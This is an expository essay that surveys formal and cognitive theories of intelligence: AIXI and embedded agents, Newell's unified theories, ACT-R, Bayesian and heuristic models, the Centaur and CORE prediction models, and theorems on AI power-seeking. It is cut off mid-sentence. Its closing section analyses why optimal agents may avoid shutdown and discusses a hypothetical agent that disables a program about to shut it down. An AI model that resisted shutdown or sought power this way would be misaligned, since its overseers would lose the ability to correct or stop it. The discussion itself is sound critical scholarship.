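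They illustrate this with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory, the agent should defect, because it then gets more whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks that the copy will make the same choice with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5(1-p)+p$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above five sevenths. This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence.

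Causal decision theory, the rival view, counts only what an action causes, and the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues think this view is correct only for an agent that is separate from its environment. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always links an agent's policy to its surroundings, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

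These predictions become accurate only if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange with two agents. Suppose we add Alice's policy to Bob's list of hypotheses. Bob's predictions change, so his best policy changes, and the new policy may not be on Alice's list. If we add it there, Alice's best policy changes too. The solution is to find a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents who use that set. Earlier work did this with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a similar device exists for their agents.

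This is a real mathematical achievement, and it overcomes AIXI's inability to model agents as powerful as itself. Several acknowledged problems remain. The agents are still incomputable, and they predict one another consistently only because they all consult the same oracle, which in effect has their agreement built in. Two companies' AI systems would have no such oracle. The theory also doesn't yet explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure. The change also makes dogmatic beliefs more dangerous, because an embedded agent can treat its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

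### A ceiling of unknown height

Researchers still use AIXI to reason about systems that people might build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places machines on a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, an end point that real systems can only approach. A superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010.

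According to the report, its use of the intelligence measure "is not literal" and a significant gap remains between the theory and AI practice. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and provably improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a modern combustion engine.

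AIXI is less useful as a benchmark than the thermodynamic limit on engine efficiency, because engineers can calculate that limit. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work, so an engineer whose engine manages 40 per cent knows it can improve by at most 10 percentage points. Nobody can compute AIXI's score, so nobody can say how far below it a given system is.

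The upper limit set by AIXI is also an average over all computable environments. According to the report, a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is sure to do better only once the tests are broad enough. We only care about environments in our own world, so the theorem doesn't limit what a machine could do here.

Some of the theory carries over to bounded systems. If an agent with unlimited computing power can't foresee the shot in the thirteenth round from twelve rounds of evidence, an agent with less can't either, except by luck or with a prior that happens to favour that outcome. AIXI's abilities don't carry over in the same way. AIXI can learn a 20-bit rule from very little data because it has already considered every program of 20 bits or fewer. A machine that can't search them all may need far more data or may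 never find the rule.

Genewein and colleagues see a possible link between AIXI and real systems in the way language models are trained. Training a model to predict text is mathematically close to training it to compress text, so a large model may be a rough but practical version of AIXI's predictor. Developers could then add planning. Genewein and colleagues say their theoretical arguments for this route to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive. Using the link to make predictions about real systems would require an estimate of how fast performance falls as the approximation gets worse, like the one physicists have for Newton's formula. Meulemans and colleagues list this as an open problem. They expect any practical system to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know whether its performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

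## Unified theories of human cognition

Unlike AIXI, human minds can be studied by experiment. Psychologists had run many experiments by the early 1970s, but Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and artificial intelligence, doubted that the results were forming a coherent account of the mind.

*You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973) lists 59 effects that psychologists had found, such as the extra time people need to process a negative and their good memory for the end of a list. Each effect had led to many more experiments, often meant to settle a question with two possible answers. Newell lists 24 such questions, including whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once and whether learning is gradual or sudden, and says that they only became less clear over the years. For example, people who hear three items in each ear at the same time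 find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report the pairs they heard together. Researchers were still proposing new explanations of this effect eighteen years and some hundreds of papers after the first one.

He blamed this partly on people's flexibility. The same person can do the same task by several methods, so a critic can always explain a result by suggesting another method. Averaging across people adds to the problem because it can hide how each person learned. If ten people each learn a word suddenly, one on the first attempt, one on the second and so on, the average rises smoothly by 10 percentage points per attempt, though nobody learned gradually.

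Newell suggested that psychologists build models complete enough to perform the task, or study every aspect of one complicated task such as chess, or write a single program that could take in and carry out the instructions for many different experiments. He spent much of his later career on the third approach. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he presented his program Soar as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until he died in 1992. His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* argues that a single mind does all the remembering, learning and planning, so a theory of any one of these has to fit with theories of the others. A mechanism proposed to explain one result then has to work in every other experiment too.

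### Symbols

In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon proposed a more general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a group of voltages in a computer, that can form part of a larger expression. A physical symbol system stores expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. Some of its expressions stand for things, and others are instructions that it can carry out.

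Newell and Simon claimed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. They meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent.

Language models make it easier to see what the hypothesis rules out. They run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, so a generally intelligent language model would support the sufficiency claim even if nothing in its network resembled the symbols that Newell and Simon had in mind. The necessity claim is trivially true of such a model, for the same reason. It is a real claim about the brain, which nobody built as a digital computer. If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that works like stored, recombinable expressions, the claim would be false of the best example of general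 intelligence we have. (A defender could not rescue it with arbitrary labels for brain states, for the reasons that Chalmers gave about Putnam's rock.)

The hypothesis doesn't specify which symbols people use or how fast they use them. To specify these, psychologists need a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and mechanisms in which they can write a model of any task.

### Adding 4 and 3

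ACT-R, an architecture that the psychologist John Anderson developed, has one memory for facts and another for rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. A simple model of a girl who has to type the answer to 4 + 3 might go like this:

1. If the goal is to add two numbers, ask memory for a matching fact.
2. If memory returns a fact, copy its answer into the goal.
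3. If the goal contains an answer, type it.

Between the first two rules, the model has to wait for memory. Leaving out noise and the effects of context, a fact's activation is

$$A=\ln\sum_j t_j^{-d},$$

where $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the $j$th time she practised the fact and $d$ is the rate of forgetting. The time to retrieve it is $Fe^{-A}$, where $F$ is a scaling factor. Let $d$ be 0.5 and $F$ be 0.1. If she practised 4 + 3 = 7 once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and retrieval takes 1 second. The three rules add 0.15 seconds. If seeing the problem and pressing the key take another half a second, the model predicts an answer after 1.65 seconds. If she had also practised the fact 25 seconds ago, the sum would be 0.3 and the prediction would fall to 0.98 seconds. If the activation is too low, retrieval fails, and a further rule might have her count up from 4.

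The theory is harder to test when a psychologist chooses $F$ and $d$ to match the data. Suppose the girl takes 1 second to retrieve a fact she practised 100 seconds ago and 2 seconds to retrieve another she practised 400 seconds ago. The values above fit both times exactly. But if the older fact had taken 3 seconds, a $d$ of 0.79 and an $F$ of 0.026 would have fitted just as well. The two parameters can fit any two retrieval times, as long as the older fact isn't retrieved faster. The theory can be tested only if the psychologist then keeps both parameters fixed. For a third fact, practised 1,600 seconds ago, the first pair of values predicts 4 seconds and the second predicts 9.

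The rules leave the modeller even more freedom. The modeller can include the counting rule if the girl is slower on 4 + 3 than on 4 + 1, and leave it out if she isn't. Newell had made much the same complaint about a well-known model of memory by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin. It specified the memories in quantitative detail but not how people decide what to do next, so modellers had to make up a separate model for each task.

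Defenders of architectures answer that the fixed parts restrict what a modeller can do with the free ones. A girl who counts up three steps must take longer than one who counts up one step, because each step needs its own rules and retrieval. ACT-R modellers also usually leave $d$ at 0.5. One of Newell's examples was Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply numbers such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen parameters, which he measured in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them to fit the multiplication times. Popov (2023) wants a much stricter standard, under which a theory of memory should predict what each person will do in any new memory task, with no refitting except from a standard set of tests. If psychologists adopted it, the theory would also need to determine the modeller's choice of rules.

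### An engine without symbols

The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a rival general language in the 1990s. His favourite example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine down. If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms, $l$ their length, $\omega$ the speed of the spindle, $g$ the strength of gravity and $r$ the friction, then

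$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=\omega^2\sin\theta\cos\theta-\frac gl\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

With arms half a metre long, the angle settles at 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians a second and at 57 degrees when it turns at 6.

An engineer could do the same job with a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The governor has no such steps, because the speed and the angle continuously change each other. Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis is that minds are more like the governor than the program, and that scientists will understand them best through equations that describe this kind of continuous change.

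A computer is also a dynamical system in the broad sense that its state changes over time according to a rule, so van Gelder counted only systems whose states are quantities, where the distance between two states affects what happens next. With this restriction, the dynamical hypothesis could be false, but most of its testable content still comes from particular models. One such model addresses an error that babies make at about ten months. After finding a toy under lid A several times, they often reach for A again even when they have just watched someone hide the toy under lid B. In this model, each reach leaves a trace that pulls the next one in the same direction, and the trace depends on the position of the body. In 1999 Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues reported that babies made the error less often if someone stood them up before hiding the toy under B. A theorist could devise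 a symbolic explanation for this result, but a symbolic theory would have given researchers less reason to try the experiment.

### Sight and touch

Bayesian models of cognition describe people as combining evidence with prior beliefs according to the rules of probability. They usually do not specify how the brain does this, which is one way they differ from the idea that the whole brain minimises free energy.

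In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks used such a model to predict how people judge the height of a ridge that they can both see and feel. Suppose sight suggests 52 millimetres with a standard deviation of 2, and touch suggests 58 with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each cue by one over its variance:

$$\frac{52/4+58/16}{1/4+1/16}=53.2.$$

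Sight gets 80 per cent of the weight. The variance of the combined estimate is $1/(1/4+1/16)=3.2$, which is lower than for either cue alone. If blurring the picture raises sight's standard deviation to 8, its weight falls to 20 per cent and the estimate rises to 56.8 millimetres.

Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of sight and touch separately, then used those measurements to predict how people would combine the two. Their participants came close to the prediction, relying more on touch as the image got noisier. This is a good test because the measurements came first and the participants could have kept relying on sight.

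The calculation assumed that people have no strong prior expectation about the ridge. If people had reported 50 millimetres instead of 53.2, a modeller could say that they expected a height of 46.8, with a variance of 3.2, because the average of 46.8 and 53.2 is 50. If they had reported 56, an expected height of 58.8 would work equally well. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian models have this freedom. Modellers choose the priors, the likelihoods (how probable each observation is under each hypothesis) and sometimes the costs of errors, often after seeing the data, and then present the fit as evidence that people reason almost optimally. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much Bayesian work explains behaviour by the structure of the environment and ignores psychological mechanisms. They wanted psychologists to keep using Bayesian models but connect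 them with mechanisms.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had confused a framework with the models that people write in it. Andrews gave much the same answer for the free energy principle. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues added that Bayesian modellers don't have to claim that people are optimal. Their reply means giving up the general claim that the mind is Bayesian and supporting each model with its own evidence. Ernst and Banks's model has such evidence, but a prior of 46.8 millimetres would need some independent evidence, such as a survey of the ridges people normally handle.

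### Many rules of thumb

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues doubt that one method covers all of human judgement. They think people have a collection of simple rules, or heuristics, each of which suits some environments and not others.

One of these rules is called take-the-best. Suppose four experts, listed from most to least reliable, have each rated two products good (1) or bad (0). Product A's ratings are 1, 0, 0, 0 and product B's are 0, 0, 1, 1. Take-the-best picks A because it uses only the first expert who rated the products differently. Counting the good ratings picks B, by two to one. Weighting the ratings by each expert's reliability, say 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, also picks B, by 1.3 to 0.9.

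Ignoring information can help when there is little data to learn from. In a 1999 comparison across 20 real data sets, Gigerenzer's group tested how well different methods predicted which of two objects scored higher on some measure, such as which of two cities was larger. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue, was right 77 per cent of the time on the data used to fit it and 68 per cent on new data. Take-the-best, which decides using the first cue that distinguishes the two objects, went from 75 to 71 per cent. Regression lost more accuracy because it had adjusted its weights to chance patterns in the sample.

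This approach makes the limited domain part of the theory, since each heuristic comes with a claim about where it works. It also has to explain how people pick a heuristic. If the theorist assigns take-the-best to the people who pick A and counting to those who pick B, the collection of heuristics predicts no more than a freely chosen prior does. The theory needs a rule for selecting heuristics, or at least evidence from other choices by the same people.

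### A language model trained on 160 experiments

Half a century after Newell asked for one program that could do many experiments, a large group of researchers built something close to it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They quote Newell's view that unified theories are "the only way" to bring psychology's growing knowledge "under intellectual control". Griffiths co-wrote the paper, and Bowers is one of Centaur's most prominent critics.

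They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that had already learned to predict text. They then trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers had rewritten each participant's session as a text containing the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. Training rewarded the model only for predicting the human choices. It left Llama's own weights alone and added small adjustable matrices to each layer:

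$$Y=XW+\alpha XL_1L_2,$$

where $X$ is the input to the layer, $W$ the original weights, $\alpha$ a scaling factor, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the additions. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, $W$ has about 67 million numbers and the additions have about 131,000. Overall, the additions came to 0.15 per cent of the size of the original model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

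The main score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice the person actually made, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The researchers trained on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They also tried experiments that weren't in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
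|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to explore | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for people's actual choices, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. The new story replaced spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets. The three-option test is less novel than it sounds, because Psych-101 already included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was an entirely new domain, and the researchers had no specialised model to compare with Centaur there. Centaur also did well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

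All these scores come from predicting a person's next choice given their earlier ones. For a harder test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete experiments by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In a task about exploring two options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another task, some people learn by repeating whatever was rewarded and others by working out how the task is structured. Centaur's runs included both kinds of learning and mixtures of the two, so they did not simply reproduce an average over methods, which Newell had warned against. Centaur also predicted people's choices more accurately (64 per cent) than those of an artificial agent with matched statistics (35 per cent).

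Unlike the freely adjusted models above, Centaur makes definite predictions that can be badly wrong. A large network could learn to imitate almost any sequence of choices, but once training stops, the probabilities it gives for experiments outside its training data are fixed.

### Habits and instructions

A model can predict people's choices without any information about the options. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons and repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time, for whatever reason. A program that uses only this habit to make predictions scores 0.50, better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 (lower is better).

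Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task and kept the history of choices, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when they removed the history. People do tend to repeat their choices, so a model can legitimately use that tendency to predict them. But a good score doesn't show whether Centaur captures how people learn from rewards or only the repetition.

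In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four with the instructions removed, and on two with everything removed except the record of button presses. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did.

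Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The test with only button presses supports this conclusion. The order to answer "J" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still contained the participant's real choices, and after a few rounds it was clear that the participant was not obeying. A person asked to guess the next choice should also ignore the order. A better test would give the order at the start of a session and let Centaur make all the choices itself. Liu and Ding also note that Centaur's scores got significantly worse in all three conditions, so it was using some of the information they removed.

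The criticism matters for Newell's project because he wanted a program that did each task by following its instructions. A person who has never seen an experiment can usually do the task after reading one page of instructions.

### Two clocks

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the original tests weren't severe enough to show whether Centaur reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also argue that nothing in the model corresponds to basic limits on human thought, so it behaves absurdly in simple experiments. Even if it behaved like a person, they add, predicting human behavior successfully would not explain it.

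The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers's team found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. According to a news story on Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people can usually recall about seven, and the team could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. These failures are evidence against the idea that Centaur can stand in for a person in any experiment, but not against its predictions for experiments like those in Psych-101, where such limits rarely determine what comes next in the text.

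Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time even though opening one reveals little about how the other works. Binz and colleagues do offer evidence about how Centaur works internally. Its internal states predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did during a task, and slightly better while people read sentences. This shows that the states carry some of the same information as the brain activity, but not that the brain processes it in the same way. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues treat matching behaviour as a sign of a deeper likeness between the model and human cognition. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they describe translating the model into a unified theory as the next step.

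Musslick (2025) argues that a model can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't capture the underlying mechanism. Biologists find AlphaFold useful, for example, though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a simulator of human participants has to reproduce known effects across many tasks and work in new experiments, and he thinks Centaur doesn't yet do this reliably.

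Binz and colleagues give one good example of a prediction leading to an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between products with four expert ratings. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than take-the-best, counting or weighting alone, but Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 to the rule's 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it.

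The researchers replaced the rule with a blend of counting and take-the-best, which scored 71.7. With 70 per cent of the weight on take-the-best, for example, the blend picks the product rated 1, 0, 0, 0 over one rated 0, 0, 1, 1, but not over one rated 0, 1, 1, 0. The researchers learned from Centaur how much was left to explain and could then write a rule that anyone can read, although Centaur itself didn't explain anything here.

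### A much smaller model

Binz's group doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply to these critics, but two of its later papers bear on the dispute. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On the Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This shows that Centaur's training helps with new tasks, but it doesn't answer Xie and Zhu's criticism, because people's habits of repeating or switching might also carry over from one task to another.

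Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, go back to something more like Newell's approach. Their model, CORE, has a stack of memories built on a few old psychological principles, such as forgetting and learning from prediction errors. Reduced to a single number $m$, each memory changes like this:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\alpha m+\beta(x-\alpha m).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the memory that is kept, $x$ is the outcome and $\beta$ is the learning rate. If $m$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the memory fades to 0.45. An outcome of 1 then gives a surprise of 0.55, which raises the memory to 0.67. In the full model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the context in a way learned during training.

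CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 155,000 times fewer than Centaur. Binz and Schulz fitted it to 137 experiments from 62 studies, and it predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of the studies. Averaged over all the choices, CORE scored 0.44 and Centaur 0.65. The comparison favours CORE, because it had trained on other sessions from all of these experiments and Centaur had not. Even so, CORE starts with no knowledge of language, which suggests that predicting choices in these experiments takes much less than a large language model contains.

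Binz and Schulz also let CORE do the experiments by itself and checked whether it reproduced the original findings, a test close to the one Bowers and colleagues had wanted for Centaur. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement. Without the stack of memories, it reproduced only 22. Psychologists can learn things from removing a part and seeing which effects disappear that they can't learn from a good score. But CORE relies on hundreds of thousands of fitted numbers instead of rules that a modeller writes for each task. Binz and Schulz admit that its principles are easier to interpret than its calculations, since nobody has a theory of how the trained model sets its learning rates or selects what to store.

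### Outside the laboratory

The 160 experiments resemble one another. Binz and colleagues chose studies that had public data on every choice and that they could turn into text without losing much information. Most were about learning and decision-making, and the participants came mainly from rich, Western, educated populations. In the CORE data, experiments typically lasted less than an hour, so they don't show how people learn over weeks or months.

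Laboratory experiments are also shielded in Cartwright's sense. Experimenters tell participants what the options are, what counts as success and when to stop. A woman deciding whether to leave her job has to think of the options herself, and may never find out whether she chose well. A model can predict button presses in all 160 experiments without accounting for how people come up with options or judge success on their own. CORE's failures already suggest that this matters. It did worst on language and social judgement, and Binz and Schulz suspect that this is because people bring outside knowledge to those tasks.

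Predicting individuals is harder still. When Binz and colleagues gave language models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, the models' predictions of that person's choices hardly changed. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, essays and online posts as well as experiments. Chiron predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. When it estimated traits such as anxiety from what people had written, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with the people's own reports. This was higher than its rivals achieved, but it accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between people. Questionnaires and posts are also limited to what people write, which may differ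 from what they do.

Success across many experiments is good evidence that a model will predict the next experiment of the same kind, and Centaur's results with magic carpets and logic problems extend this evidence to somewhat different experiments. But nobody has a way to measure how much deciding to leave a job differs from choosing between two slot machines, so nobody can estimate how a model's error grows as decisions become less like those in the experiments. Binz and Schulz propose collecting data from people in everyday settings over weeks and months, which would show whether a model given only an hour of someone's behaviour can predict what they do months later.

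## Theorems about AI agents and the systems they are applied to

Researchers can't run experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet, so some have tried to prove how such systems would have to behave. Three of their results have spread as general claims about AI: that advanced agents will seek power, that capable agents must contain a model of the world, and that nobody can make a human-like AI by training it on human behaviour.

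Most of the debate about these theorems is over which systems they cover, so the four questions asked earlier apply here. Can we check a theorem's conditions without first checking its conclusion? Does the real system meet those conditions? Does the conclusion still hold if they are slightly violated? And what does the conclusion still rule out?

### One room on the left, three on the right

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to get the job done. Some researchers think intelligent machines really would tend to seek power like this, and others think the fear comes from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the dispute into a mathematical question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.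 (One of them is Rohin Shah, who came up with the twitching robot.)

Suppose a cleaning robot can turn left, where its owner will switch it off for good, or right, where it can stay forever in a kitchen, a hall or a study. A reward function assigns a number to each of these four final states, and the optimal policy is to go to the state with the highest number. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a three in four chance that turning right is optimal.

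We can make the same point without probabilities. Take the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and assign them to the final states in all 24 possible orders. Being off has the highest reward in six of these orders, so the optimal robot turns right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the members of each orbit.

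Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that are optimal for the long-run average reward. Suppose two sets of final states don't overlap, and swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Then at least as many members of every orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single final state, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads only to "game over", while staying alive leaves thousands of other final states open.

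The formal definition of "power" is roughly the best reward an agent can get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, and the corridor to the three rooms has a power of 0.75, which is the average value of the highest of three draws.

### Where the count goes wrong

The robot in this example loses nothing by waiting. Now suppose that it discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of what follows by $\gamma$, and that the three rooms are $k$ steps further away than the off switch, with no reward along the way. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that turning right is optimal is

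$$\tfrac34\gamma^k.$$

With ten extra steps, this is 74 per cent for a $\gamma$ of 0.999 but 26 per cent for a $\gamma$ of 0.9, so at the lower value most reward functions favour the off switch. For this small example, we have the same kind of error estimate as for Newton's formula, and it is just as useful.

The assumption about rewards is harder to check. Designers do not choose reward functions at random. Suppose that they value obedience, so the reward for being off is spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the reward for each room only between 0 and 0.5. The optimal policy then turns right 37.5 per cent of the time. The theorem about orbits is still true, but it gives equal weight to rearrangements that no designer would choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only if we have no other information, and that we do have some,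 because designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour power.

The modeller also has to decide what counts as one final state. If the robot can choose which of ten shelves to sit on before its owner switches it off, and each shelf has its own reward, then turning left leads to ten final states and is optimal ten times in thirteen. If the owner picks the shelf at random, turning left is worth the average of the ten rewards, and turning right is optimal about 86 per cent of the time. We can look up the states of a video game and see what the player controls, but for an agent acting in an office, the answer depends on how the modeller describes the office.

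### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents seldom find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ in $n$ ways if each setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead to $B$, none shared with another such setting. Then, among all the rearrangements of any one setting (its orbit), at least $n$ times as many lead to $B$ as to $A$.

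For the robot at the fork, $n$ is 3. Swapping the reward for being off with that of the kitchen, the hall or the study turns the six orders that lead left into 18 that lead right. A robot that always looks for the *lowest* reward or one that picks a final state at random is also retargetable.

But a robot can be competent without being retargetable. One example is a robot that considers the off switch first and accepts any reward of 2 or more. Being off is worth at least 2 in 18 of the 24 orders, so this robot turns left in three quarters of them. It always gets a reward of at least 2, yet its behavior reverses the conclusion.

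Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game, and changing the rewards would change where it ends up. This trend seems plausible, since developers want methods that can teach a system any task they choose, but it doesn't show that any particular training method is retargetable.

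Turner and Tadepalli say that their results are less worrying for systems that are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. For example, if the twitching robot's rewards attach to sequences of commands, whatever those commands achieve, then neither "twitch" nor "keep still" has an advantage, because each begins 512 of the 1,024 sequences.

### The philosophers' objections, and Turner's

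The philosopher David Thorstad argues that power-seeking theorems do not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One gap is that "power" in these theorems means having options, and an agent can gain options without taking them from anyone else. A robot in the kitchen, for example, has more options than a robot that is off. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower other agents.

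The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that a superintelligent agent would pursue it. He finds that even randomly chosen desires create some bias towards keeping options open, but he thinks such biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best. The second claim requires evidence about which goals AI systems will have, and it holds only if power is worth the effort of getting it. Turner and colleagues themselves describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

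Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, came to doubt part of this account. In a 2022 post called *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote, he argued that a reward changes a network during training but need not become what the trained network pursues. A robot rewarded for clean floors might have learned to go where the dust usually was. In that case, counting the reward functions that favour the kitchen doesn't tell us what the robot will do at the fork.

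Defenders have two replies. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones, which covers small planning mistakes. The retargetability theorem goes further, because its setting can be any training input, as long as changing that input redirects the trained system. This answers Turner's objection only for training processes that work that way. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli call their own argument speculation.

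### Why misconduct would not confirm the theorem

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a report, and the agent disables a program that was about to shut it down. The theorem has a proof, so its truth doesn't depend on this incident. Whether the agent meets the theorem's conditions is still an open question, and the incident is weak evidence about it.

The agent's behaviour has too many other possible explanations. The agent may have imitated stories about machines that resist shutdown, or misunderstood what the program was for. Its training may have rewarded only finished reports, and that reward would explain the behaviour without our having to count other reward functions. The theorem is also about shares of reward functions, which we can't estimate from one agent with one objective.

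A better experiment would recreate the fork by giving the agent four possible outcomes, one of them shutdown, and telling it the reward for each. The test would be repeated for all 24 orderings of the rewards. An optimal agent would accept shutdown in exactly the six orderings where shutdown has the highest reward. An agent that resisted shutdown in all 24 might be more dangerous, but the theorem would not explain its behaviour, because the agent would not be maximising the stated rewards.

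### What an agent's bets reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) claim to have proved, in *General agents contain world models*, that a general agent must have a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action, with a limit on the error. If they are right, a general agent cannot be built using the approach that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world inside itself.

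Their environments have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

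They assume only that the agent is competent. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less, it must satisfy

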